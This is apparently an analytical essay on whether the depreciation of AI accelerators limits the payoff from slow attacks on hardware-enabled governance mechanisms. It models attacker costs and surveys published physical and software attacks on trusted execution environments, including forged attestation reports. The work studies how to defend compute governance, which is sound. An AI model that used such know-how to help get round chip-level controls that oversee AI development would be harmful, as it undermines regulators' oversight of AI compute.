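# How the depreciation of AI chips limits the payoff from slow hardware attacks

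## The claim that a slow attack on an AI chip arrives too late to pay

AI accelerators are processors designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers of the most capable systems use tens of thousands of them, and a handful of companies dominate their supply, above all the designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. The chips interest people who want to regulate AI because they come from so few suppliers and must be manufactured, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. Researchers and legislators have proposed controls that would report where a chip is or what it computes, or stop it from working without a valid permission.

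Defeating the controls on a well-protected AI chip may take its owner years. Meanwhile, the chip loses value as newer, faster ones come onto the market. Some researchers count this depreciation as a defence in its own right, because the chip may hardly be worth unlocking by the time the attack works. Whether they are right depends on how long the attack takes, how long the chip stays useful, and how quickly its value falls.

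### What the mechanisms would do

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or on an AI chip that reports on or restricts the chip's use. A governed chip is an AI chip with such a mechanism built in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs, drawing on a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

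The strictest of them is the expiring licence, a small digital file that permits a set amount of computation. The provider signs each licence with a private cryptographic key. The chip uses the matching public key, stored in memory that the owner cannot alter, to tell genuine licences from forged ones. A serial number keeps the owner from using the same licence twice, and a device number ties it to a single chip. A meter on the chip counts the work done, for instance in clock cycles or in bytes moved to and from memory. When the count reaches the limit, the chip shuts down or slows until the owner loads a new licence. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips, under the name Intel On Demand, though for commercial reasons. Meters are also useful without licences, since a developer could use the readings to show an inspector how much computation a training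 run took.

Location checks estimate a chip's distance from servers at known places by timing its replies. Each server sends a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with its own private key. Measurements from several servers narrow the chip's position to a region. The check depends on the key staying secret. An owner who can read out the key can load it onto a second chip in a permitted country, use that chip to answer the challenges, and ship the original anywhere.

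*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that new firmware, the low-level code inside a device, could make existing accelerators depend on occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. It also describes the usual physical attack on such a scheme. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment when the chip checks the firmware's signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the check wrongly passes.

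### Why the owner may be the attacker

Most work on chip security aims to protect a device's user from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that the user of a governed chip may be the adversary. An owner can keep the chip on a bench for as long as necessary, open it, and destroy spare units to learn how it works. The owner may also not be the customer the manufacturer had in mind. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a US Senate committee in December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said the leak occurred "somewhere down the road", among the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers.

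How well an enclosure deters such an owner depends a good deal on whether the owner fears discovery. Petrie and Aarne distinguish an enclosure that shows signs of tampering from one that permanently disables the accelerator when someone tries to open it. The first kind deters a company that expects inspectors and would have to explain a broken seal. Only the second kind is much use against a smuggler, who expects no inspectors. It also slows the attacker's research, since each failed attempt may ruin a chip.

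### The argument from planned obsolescence

In a short passage on planned obsolescence and design diversity, O'Gara and colleagues argue that the longer chips stay in service, the more time adversaries have to look for a way past the security features. They suppose that an accelerator lasts about three years, or that buyers upgrade to a new generation every two. (A generation is a family of accelerators with one main design, such as Nvidia's Hopper or Blackwell.) Turnover at that pace limits the damage an attack can do. If designers also fix the weaknesses of each generation in the next, attackers have to start again with each launch.

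Design diversity also limits the damage from a break, meaning a repeatable way to defeat the mechanism on chips of a given design. A manufacturer could produce many variants by putting important parts of the chip into reconfigurable logic, circuits whose function can change after manufacture. A break would then work on only a fraction of all chips. That does little to slow an attacker who owns mostly one variant.

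O'Gara and colleagues present depreciation as an aid to security alongside tamper-resistant enclosures and other defences, and they hedge the claim accordingly. Still, a good deal of engineering effort depends on how quickly chips lose their value. A lock that holds for three years is good enough if chips are nearly worthless by then, but if they stay worth using for seven, it fails with more than half of their useful life left.

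The argument holds only if the time to break, counted from the attacker's first access to a design until a break works repeatably, is close to the chip's useful life or longer. The passage gives no estimate of this time. Obsolescence offers no protection against a firmware flaw that someone finds in a few weeks, so the claim can only concern slow attacks, chiefly those that involve opening the chip or interfering with its circuits. O'Gara and colleagues report elsewhere that such attacks are becoming easier in some ways and harder in others. Scanning electron microscopes, which image a chip's structure, and focused ion beams, which can add or remove material on a finished chip, are getting cheaper. Machine learning has improved the methods for inferring secrets from a device's side effects, such as its power consumption. But the features on a chip keep shrinking and the layers of metal above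 them keep multiplying, which makes a particular security circuit harder to find and reach.

The idea that attackers must start again with each generation seems weaker. A designer can repair a flaw only after learning of it, and an attacker who has found one has good reason to keep it secret. If the next generation reuses the same security block, it may well have the same flaw. Repairing a known flaw in hardware may also take years. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding a change to all leading accelerator designs might take one to four years, and they mention reports that a major architectural change at Nvidia takes three years from design to roll-out. With a new generation every two years, a designer who learns of a flaw halfway through one generation may be too late to repair it in the next generation's hardware, though a firmware patch could be quicker. Even after a complete repair, the attackers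 would still have their laboratory, their trained staff and what they have learned about how the designer works. The second break probably costs less than the first, but how much less is an empirical question.

On the loss of value, the passage confuses the launch of a new generation of chips with the retirement of the old one. A launch protects the new chips if the designer has fixed the flaws, but it doesn't take the old chips out of service. A break for the old design therefore stays valuable as long as someone has a use for those chips.

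Drawing on an analysis of Nvidia's installed computing power by the research institute Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne estimate that an old generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development, the making of the most capable models, 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. If the new generation launches two years after the old one, the old chips remain useful at the frontier for 4.7 to 5.9 years from their own launch. A break that took four years would come a year too late on the three-year assumption, but on this longer estimate it would leave about eight months to almost two years of frontier use, and after that whatever less demanding work the chips can still do. Petrie and Aarne assume that installed computing power keeps growing at its recent pace, and they note that slower growth would keep old chips useful for longer.

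They need the number for a different purpose, to work out how soon accelerators with built-in mechanisms could displace those without. They estimate that this would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. The shorter a chip's useful life, the sooner ungoverned chips go out of use and the less a late break is worth, and both effects help the regulator.

### Three meanings of a chip's life

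The "lifetime" of an AI chip can mean its physical life, its economic life or its accounting life. For a taxi, the physical life might be fifteen years, ending when the engine fails for good. The economic life might be nine years, ending when fuel and repairs cost as much as the fares bring in. The accounting life might be five years, the period over which the owner's accountant spreads the purchase price, even though the taxi still earns money in its sixth year.

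An accelerator's physical life ends when it fails. Its economic life ends when running it costs more than it earns, which can happen to a chip that still works perfectly if a newer one does much more work for the same electricity. Its accounting life, called "useful life" in company filings, is the number of years over which a company spreads the chip's cost. Companies estimate this number themselves, and since 2025 investors and hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre operators, have disagreed about it. O'Gara and colleagues do not specify in their passage which of these lives lasts three years.

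The chip's economic life for the attacker matters most, within the limits of its physical life. A cloud company may remove working accelerators because it needs the space and power for better ones. An owner who can't get better ones because of export controls doesn't have that reason, and may run old chips for years after the cloud company has sold its own. The owners with the strongest motive to break a lock could therefore be those for whom the chips depreciate most slowly. This is an inference from how the controls work, not a measurement, but it is a reason to be careful about applying a commercial replacement cycle to a smuggler or a government.

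### Developing a break and rolling it out

An attacker develops a break once for each chip design, but applying it to their whole stock, known as roll-out, may take time and money for every chip. Roll-out costs almost nothing if the break is software that exploits a firmware flaw, but if someone has to open an enclosure and alter a circuit, the cost grows with the number of chips, and the work will ruin some of them.

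O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators as an example of what a frontier developer uses. If a technician needs one hour to modify each chip, 100,000 chips would take about fifty people a year. At ten hours per chip, the work would take five hundred people a year or fifty people a decade, and after a decade depreciation would have removed the payoff. A defender can therefore gain from making each chip tedious to modify, even if the research needed for the attack takes no longer. O'Gara and colleagues mention packaging materials that are hard to work with, and components that don't run when paired with unfamiliar ones. They also cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for data-centre use, so hardware rework on an industrial scale is plausible.

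### What is in force in late 2026

These assumptions are untested in the case that matters most, because no widely used accelerator yet combines an expiring licence with strong physical protection. The closest system in use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which estimates location from server data and communication delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia told emerging cloud providers outside the United States that they must deploy it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The requirement is a company condition, not a law, and Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for ignoring it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

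The US Chip Security Act would require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year of enactment, according to the March 2026 committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Periodic on-site audits would qualify, so the press reports that often call the bill a tracking mandate overstate it. Congress had not passed it by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the proposals that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans a stricter bill under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

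Fleet Intelligence dates only from 2025, and it is software. Even a quick defeat of it would be weak evidence of how long a licence lock in silicon would hold. The evidence on how long such a lock would take to break is therefore indirect, and has to come from attacks on other chips and other locked devices.

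## Theory: how much a late break is worth

Security engineers have long accepted that protection only has to last as long as what it protects is worth taking. In *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Schneier (1996) says that encrypted data are "probably safe" if breaking the encryption costs more than the data are worth, or takes longer than the data must stay secret. He says "probably" because someone may always find a better attack. A later chapter of the book notes that commodity traders need secrecy for minutes, while plans for a new product may need it for a year or two. The same chapter gives a specification in which an attacker with $100 million should have at most one chance in about four billion of breaking the system within a year, even if technology improves by 30% annually.

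The textbook chapter *Is There a Security Problem in Computing?* calls the rule that something needs protection only until it loses its value the Principle of Adequate Protection. Its example is a set of economic statistics due for release in 24 hours. A cipher that takes an outsider more than 24 hours to break is good enough, because the statistics will be public by then. The chapter applies the principle mainly to data and only in some cases to hardware, which it says has a relatively long life and loses value gradually. With a gradual decline, there is no date after which the lock can safely fail, so the value of a late break depends on how much the hardware is still worth at that age.

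In *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*, the military engineers Huber and Scott (1999) see little sense in heavily protecting a weapon's custom chip if commercial chips will match it within three to five years. They would also question spending $10 million on five years of protection in a programme with a $50 million development budget, but they look much more favourably on getting ten years for the same money in a larger programme. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, a US weapons programme's protection plan should now include an estimate of how long its measures will delay reverse engineering.

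The comparison with AI chips is imperfect. Huber and Scott want to protect the secrets inside a chip, which lose their value once a rival can buy something as good. But a lock on an accelerator restricts use of the chip itself, and an owner who can't get better chips may still need it.

### The payoff for an owner with many chips

Suppose an owner has N governed chips of one design. Developing a break costs F, which the owner pays once. This covers the laboratory, the staff and the chips that the work destroys, which may be numerous: Anagnostopoulos (2013–14), in *The role of cost in the integration of security features*, a student essay on smartcards, notes that hardware attacks often need many identical chips. Roll-out then costs c for each chip. If the break is ready when the chips are T years old, and the use it frees is worth V(T) per chip at that age, the attack pays when

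N × (V(T) − c) > F.

The break-even fleet, the number of chips at which the owner just recovers the development cost, is F / (V(T) − c). If roll-out costs more per chip than the freed use is worth, no fleet is large enough to recover that cost.

Suppose a chip cost $30,000 and the break comes when it is three years old. (All inputs here and below are illustrative round numbers, not estimates of any real attack or market.) Under straight-line depreciation, the chip loses the same amount of value each year until the end of its life. At age three, it is worth nothing if its life is three years, 40% of its cost if five years, and 50% if six. If it instead loses 30% of its remaining value each year, it is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, of its cost.

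On the five-year life, V is $12,000. With c at $1,000 and F at $50 million, each converted chip contributes $11,000, so the break-even fleet is about 4,545 chips. That number falls to about 3,570 with the six-year life and rises to about 5,380 with the 30% yearly loss, while with the three-year life the attack never pays.

Fleet size matters more than these differences suggest. An owner of 100,000 chips, roughly the scale of a frontier developer, would gain $1.1 billion from the $50 million attack on the five-year assumption, even though the chips have lost 60% of their value. The attack stops paying for this owner only when V falls to $1,500, or 5% of the purchase price. V reaches that level after four years and nine months under five-year straight-line depreciation, and after more than eight years at a 30% yearly loss. An owner of 5,000 chips needs V to be at least $11,000, so a break later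 than about three years would lose money on either assumption. Depreciation is therefore a much better defence against small owners than against large ones.

The formula treats the chips as already paid for. Someone who bought new chips at $30,000 each solely to unlock them three years later, for $12,000 worth of use each, would lose money on every one. This discourages buying governed chips in order to break them, unless they can do permitted work in the meantime. But once a break exists, the attacker can look for second-hand locked chips, which may be cheap because few other buyers can use them.

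### Only the blocked use counts

V(T) is the part of the chip's value at age T that the owner couldn't get with the lock in place. An expired licence may only slow the chip or, as O'Gara and colleagues add, restrict a single function such as memory transfers. Suppose the three-year-old chip could do $12,000 worth of work at full speed and still does $4,000 worth when throttled. Breaking the lock then adds $8,000 worth of work, and the break-even fleet grows from 4,545 to about 7,140 chips. A location lock leaves the chip fully usable in permitted countries, so an owner with a data centre in one of them gains only the extra benefit of running the chip somewhere else.

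Legal alternatives also limit V. If the owner could buy licences for the rest of the chip's life for $3,000, the break saves at most $3,000, and it takes 25,000 chips to recover the development cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets a similar security standard, under which physical protection against companies and well-funded private groups needn't be perfect as long as getting round it costs more than complying. But that standard assumes the owner can buy a licence. For an owner whom the authorities would never license, V has no such limit, and keeping chips from such owners is one of the main purposes of a lock.

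### Costs that grow with the number of chips

A break in firmware and a break that needs work on every chip can cost the same to develop but have very different payoffs. In cybercrime research, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* similarly distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, from attacks that take effort for each victim. In the example above, free roll-out would reduce the break-even fleet only slightly, to about 4,170 chips. A roll-out cost of $10,000 per chip would raise it to 25,000, and at $12,000 per chip no fleet would be large enough to break even.

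Ansari thinks the most sophisticated physical attacks are among the most expensive. A state with a specialised laboratory could edit a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam, but he considers doing this to thousands of chips economically implausible. He gives no cost per chip, so this is a judgement about c rather than a measurement. It also doesn't cover a laboratory attack on a few chips that uncovers a secret or a flaw common to all of them.

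Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a design that would make c as high as possible. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small security blocks that independently check licences and control logic that the chip needs. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100. Ansari considers that transistor budget tight once designers add protection against voltage glitches and against leaks through power consumption. Having many blocks also helps little if they all share a logical flaw, because one exploit might then defeat them all. Petrie proposes mixing several block designs in each chip to address this.

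Petrie wants the blocks to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, and names a clandestine project with perhaps $1 billion as the main threat. Ten thousand three-year-old chips at $12,000 each are worth $120 million. Even if roll-out were free, it would take more than 83,000 such chips to recover $1 billion. A project that spent close to its full budget on 10,000 chips would therefore need a motive other than their market value.

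Roll-out may also ruin some chips. If one in ten fails during conversion, the average gain in the five-year case falls from $11,000 to $9,800 and the break-even fleet rises to about 5,100. The change is modest because a chip that was locked anyway is a small loss.

### Chips of different ages

The calculations so far assume that every chip was bought on launch day, but real owners buy over time. Suppose they buy evenly over the two years after launch, and the break comes three years after launch. The chips are then one to three years old, with an average age of two. On average, they retain 33% of their cost if they have a three-year life, 60% with a five-year life and 67% with a six-year life. The change is greatest for the three-year life. There, an attack that could never pay when every chip was three years old now breaks even at about 5,500 chips, because the newest chips still have two-thirds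 of their value.

This calculation measures each chip's age from the day of purchase, which suits wear and accounting but may overstate the attacker's gain. If chips lose value mainly because better designs come out, the last chips sold are already partly obsolete on delivery, because their design is two years old. In the extreme case, where only the age of the design matters, all the chips are worth the same when the break arrives, and the average falls back to 0%, 40% or 50% of the launch price. The true average presumably lies between these figures and the ones based on purchase date.

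The payoff also includes chips that the owner acquires after the break. These chips lose no value before the break, so the payoff grows if the manufacturer keeps selling the broken design.

### A break that may come early or late

Nobody begins a research project of this kind knowing when it will succeed. A simple way to model the uncertainty is to assume that success is equally likely in every month the project continues, as with the decay of a radioactive atom. If h is the rate of success per year, the average wait is 1/h years. Let the chip's value shrink continuously at a rate d, so that the share left after t years is e^(−dt). Weighting the share left at each moment by the chance that the break arrives then gives the expected share:

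∫ h e^(−ht) × e^(−dt) dt = h / (h + d), with t running from zero to infinity.

If the average wait is three years, h is one-third, and a 30% yearly loss makes d about 0.357. The expected share is then about 48%, compared with 34% for a break that arrives after exactly three years.

Uncertainty about the finishing date helps the attacker because the chips lose value quickly at first and more slowly later. A project that is equally likely to take one year or five takes three years on average. Finishing early leaves the attacker with 70% of the value and finishing late leaves 17%, for an average of about 43%. A project certain to take three years would leave 34%. Compared with that, finishing early gains 36 percentage points, while finishing late loses only 17. Straight-line depreciation has a similar effect because a chip's value can't fall below zero.

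| How the chip loses value | Break at exactly three years, all chips bought at launch | Break at exactly three years, chips bought over two years | Random break, three-year average, all chips bought at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line over three years | 0% | 33% | 37% |
| Straight line over five years | 40% | 60% | 51% |
| Straight line over six years | 50% | 67% | 57% |
| 30% of remaining value each year | 34% | 50% | 48% |

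An average is the right measure for an attacker who wants to make money and can tolerate failure. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that large-scale online attacks must be profitable on average, not just in a few favourable scenarios. An owner with one fleet and one chance may care more about the risk of getting nothing.

The model favors the attacker by allowing a break in the first week, which is hardly realistic for a slow hardware attack. Suppose instead that the break takes at least two years, plus one more year on average. The average wait is still three years, but the expected share drops to 36%, barely above the 34% for a fixed date. Uncertainty therefore helps the attacker a great deal only if an early break is a real possibility. It can even hurt the attacker if chips lose their value suddenly. If a chip kept its full value for five years and then became worthless, a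 break at exactly three years would capture everything, while the original model's random break would have only about an 81% chance of arriving in time.

Attackers can also give up. Suppose the $50 million is an average, spent at about $16.7 million a year for as long as the project lasts. With 10,000 chips that lose 30% of their value a year, the project is worth continuing for about four and a half years. After that, another month of research costs more than the chance of success in that month is worth. The project has a 22% chance of finding nothing by then, but stopping saves the attacker from paying for the worst outcomes. A single fixed F would hide this saving.

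### Head starts and slow roll-outs

An attacker may start work before or after the chip launches. With a year's head start, a three-year project would produce the break when the first chips are two years old. Assuming a five-year life, these chips would be worth $18,000 each, and the break-even fleet would fall from 4,545 to about 2,940. A smuggler who obtains the first chip a year after launch would finish the same project when the first chips are four years old and worth $6,000 each, which would raise the break-even fleet to 10,000.

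Some states could plausibly get a head start. Petrie's more ambitious threat model includes governments that take part in designing or manufacturing the chips. Any attacker can also get a head start if the new generation reuses a security block from the last. Ansari regards sabotage of the supply chain as a more serious threat from states than laboratory work on individual chips. A back door inserted during design, manufacture or packaging spreads to the whole production run. In the formula, T is then zero and c is close to zero, so depreciation gives no protection.

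After the break, the chips keep losing value while they wait to be converted. If the roll-out takes a year, the average chip in the five-year example has 30% of its value left on conversion rather than 40%, and the break-even fleet rises to 6,250 chips. A crew that works at a fixed pace has only 22 months after the break, because after four years and ten months each chip is worth less than the $1,000 it costs to convert. To recover $50 million in that time, the crew must convert about 5,000 chips a year, however large the fleet is.

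At ten hours per chip, only about 25 full-time technicians would be needed to sustain that rate. At 500 hours per chip, it would take 1,250 technicians, and even at $25 an hour the wages would come to $12,500 per chip, more than a three-year-old chip is worth. To defeat a well-staffed attacker by delay, a designer would have to make the work on each chip extremely laborious, and the cost of that labor would then deter the attacker more than the delay would.

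### Where money is the wrong measure

All of this assumes an attacker who compares costs with gains. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* defends that assumption for criminals who target ordinary internet users, because their gains are limited and they must expect a profit. It also accepts that the older attacker model, which omits profit, remains appropriate where security must be very high. That older model may fit a government trying to unlock AI chips.

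Defence agencies describe their own losses in terms of military advantage rather than resale value. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), an audit for the US Senate, says that compromise of a military technology can weaken the country's advantage and shorten a weapon's useful life in combat. It adds that anti-tamper techniques will not prevent exploitation and are meant to delay or discourage it. Huber and Scott give the example of the AIM-9, an American air-to-air missile of the 1950s, which the Soviet Union acquired and copied. The price of one missile would have been a poor guide to the copy's value. O'Gara and colleagues likewise expect that secretly evading a lock on AI chips could bring military as well as economic advantages.

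For a state that can't buy accelerators freely, a better measure of V is the cost of getting the same computing power some other way. Suppose that replacing the work of one three-year-old chip with domestic or smuggled hardware would cost $40,000. The break-even fleet for the $50 million attack is then about 1,280 chips, even if a commercial owner's accounts would value the old chips at zero. Adding up values chip by chip may also be a mistake, because a government that wants to train one large model needs enough working chips at the same time, and the last few thousand it needs may be worth far more to it than the first few thousand. Old chips can still count towards that number if the state will pay for the extra electricity and wait longer.

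A chip's strategic value can also disappear faster than its market value. If a state wants to match a rival's model before a crisis or a negotiation, a break that comes a year late may be useless to it, even if the chips would still sell for half their original price. Petrie and Aarne's estimate that chips stay in frontier use for 4.7 to 5.9 years after launch is more relevant to such a state than market prices are, though the state's own deadline may be even shorter.

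A company with a 10% chance of being caught and penalized $500 million should add $50 million to the cost of the attack, which doubles the break-even fleet in the five-year example to about 9,090 chips. Ansari's standard for states is that an attack should leave evidence for inspectors to find. Such evidence makes an attack less worthwhile only for a government that still wants others to believe it is complying.

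## Laboratory evidence: how long a hardware attack takes to develop

To defeat the lock on a chip, an attacker has to obtain samples, work out how the design functions, find a weakness, and turn one lucky success into a method that works reliably. Obtaining samples is rarely difficult for an owner of governed chips. Understanding the design is harder, because manufacturers publish little about their security circuits.

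Nvidia's confidential computing, a feature that keeps a customer's data and models secret from whoever runs the server, gives an idea of the difficulty. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to piece together how it works because it relies on proprietary components and undocumented functions. The feature arrived with the Hopper generation, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Their paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, came out about four years later, though the work itself may have taken far less time. An attacker who had leaked design files or hired a former Nvidia engineer could skip much of that work.

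### How certifiers score the time

People who certify smartcards, such as bank cards, put numbers on these steps. Laboratories in the European Union's certification scheme attack each new design and award points for the time an attack takes and for the skill, inside knowledge, samples and equipment it needs. More points mean a harder attack. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the rules. A total of 31 or more counts as resistance to attackers of "high" potential, and a total below 16 earns no rating, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body.

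The scheme builds on the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. The standard's general method scores an attack as a whole, but smartcard certifiers score finding the attack separately from repeating it on another card, because the risk changes once someone publishes instructions. This is similar to the distinction between developing an attack and deploying it.

| Time the attack takes | Points for finding it | Points for repeating it |
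|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| More than four months (exceptional cases) | 6 | 10 |

An attack that takes two months to find and two days to repeat earns nine points for time, so the other 22 of the 31 points have to come from the other factors. Repetition earns more points than discovery because the scoring assumes that a second attacker starts with complete written instructions. ENISA concedes that this is a worst case, since rival criminal gangs may not share what they learn. The assumption fits a state or company converting its own fleet fairly well, because the researchers and technicians work for the same employer.

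The scale is little help in judging whether a lock will hold for three years. It stops at four months, so an attack that takes five months to find scores the same as one that takes three years. Testing a new chip should take about three person-months, and an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking it, so any longer estimate is an extrapolation. A "high" rating therefore means that a competent laboratory found no easy attack in a few months.

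Above the last row, the evaluator can declare an attack "not practical", meaning it would not succeed in time to be useful to the attacker. This rule applies the depreciation argument to certification. ENISA prefers to decide case by case, but where a general figure is necessary, it suggests three to five years, the time after which issuers normally replace a generation of cards. If a bank cancels a lost card's keys within days, even a one-week attack on that card comes too late, but an attack on a key that the whole system shares may still be useful if it takes a year.

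The comparison with cards makes AI chips look more secure than they are. A card issuer can choose when old cards stop working and send out new ones, but an AI chip stays in use until its owner retires it. An owner who intends to break the lock will not retire the chip on the regulator's schedule.

The certifiers also doubt that attackers start from nothing with each new product. The time a laboratory spends inventing a new type of attack raises a card's score only until a date that the certification body sets.

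### Attacks on server processors in 2025 and 2026

The closest published tests to an attack on a governed chip are attacks on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that encrypt a program and its data so that even the machine's administrator can't read them. In a step called attestation, the processor can also sign a report of what software it is running, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protection to the GPU. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, a remote customer checks one report from the Intel processor and another from the GPU before trusting the machine. A governed chip would use many of the same parts, including a secret key on the chip, signed firmware and signed reports.

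In autumn 2025, academic teams published three physical attacks on these protections. Each used an interposer, a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard. The ages in the table are measured from the processor's launch to the attack's publication.

| Attack | Team | Cost of equipment | Design attacked | Age | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham, Durham | Under €50 | Intel third-generation Xeon (April 2021) | About 4½ years | Reading and writing of protected memory |
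| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Under $1,000 | Intel third-generation Xeon (April 2021) | About 4½ years | A key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC | Under $1,000 | Intel fifth-generation Xeon (December 2023) | About 22 months | A key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Same team | Same equipment | AMD Zen 5 EPYC (October 2024) | About a year | Signing keys from a protected virtual machine |

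The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers led the work. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also worked against AMD's protection, and that the same group had broken it with $10 of equipment a year earlier. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap team built its device from second-hand electronics.

The manufacturers didn't treat these attacks as product failures. Intel declined to issue a vulnerability number for Battering RAM or WireTap because its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with physical access, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack. AMD planned no mitigation either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia also excludes physical attacks from its protection, as *New physical attacks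 are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) notes. These positions are reasonable for products that protect a cloud customer in a guarded data centre, but they offer no assurance to a regulator who wants to rely on the same products when a hostile owner holds them.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe using their attack against Nvidia's system. With a stolen Intel key they could forge the processor's report, and they could pass off a GPU report from a different computer as their own. An AI workload could then run unprotected while the remote customer saw a valid certificate. They did this without opening or altering a GPU. A governance scheme that relied on such reports to establish what a chip is computing, or where, could fail in the same way. An expiring licence that the accelerator checks on its own would not, because forging a report doesn't extend the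 licence.

Once the method exists, it is quick to use. WireTap takes about 45 minutes to extract a key, according to Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes. Both would score zero points for repetition time on the smartcard scale.

The equipment costs leave out wages. TEE.fail has six authors. As an illustration, since the actual effort is unpublished, if each had worked half-time for a year at a full-time salary of $100,000, the wages would come to $300,000. At the $11,000 gain per chip in the earlier five-year example, 28 chips would cover that. The $50 million in the example assumes a lock that forces attackers into much more expensive work, and these servers had no such lock.

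Expert figures for the cost of such work can also be badly wrong. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an observer could learn secrets from the pattern of a server's memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues cite that paper for a cost of about $170,000 and call such figures vastly overestimated, having carried out their own attack for less than $1,000. Part of the saving came from using outdated measuring instruments, which are cheap because laboratories have moved on to better ones, so depreciation also helps attackers.

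### What happened when the design changed

TEE.fail is a fairly direct counterexample to the assumption behind the planned obsolescence argument, that a new generation sends attackers back to the start. WireTap worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, while newer Xeons use the faster DDR5. About a month after WireTap, a team with several of the same members published TEE.fail for DDR5. Intel describes it as an extension of WireTap and says it applies to its fourth-generation, fifth-generation and Xeon 6 processors. TEE.fail may not have taken only a month to develop, but the team clearly reused a lot from WireTap.

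The underlying weakness carried over because Intel kept the same kind of encryption. The same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted, which lets an observer match patterns. Chuang and colleagues call this encryption a step back from the older version on personal computers, which Intel gave up to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Commercial pressure can thus make a newer generation weaker. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no update can change the encryption in current processors, so they will stay vulnerable for as long as anyone uses them.

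Other changes did help the defender. Intel says an integrity check available on fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 leaves its own memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, while the later B100 encrypts both. AMD's Zen 5 added a feature that hides encrypted data from malicious software on the host, but TEE.fail bypassed it by reading the data from the memory bus.

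Some attacks don't require a laboratory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, researchers at ETH Zurich presented a software attack on the same AMD protection in 2026. The attack, called Fabricked, forges attestation reports without physical access and works every time. AMD had introduced the protection about five years earlier, in 2021, but the security blog Unmitigated Risk dates an earlier software attack on it, CacheWarp, to 2023.

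GPUBreach, from the University of Toronto, attacks an Nvidia graphics card directly. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes how the attackers' program disturbs cells in the card's memory until bits flip, then exploits flaws in the driver to take over the host computer. This is serious for a cloud company that rents GPUs to strangers, but the owner of a governed chip would gain little from it because they already control the host computer.

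### What a publication date can show

The publication date of an attack puts an upper limit on how long after launch it took to break the design. TEE.fail was published about 22 months after the fifth-generation Xeon launched, so at least one team needed no more than 22 months from launch. For AMD's Zen 5, the limit is about a year. In the five-year straight-line example, a chip retains 63% of its value after 22 months and 80% after a year, so breaking it at either age would still be worthwhile.

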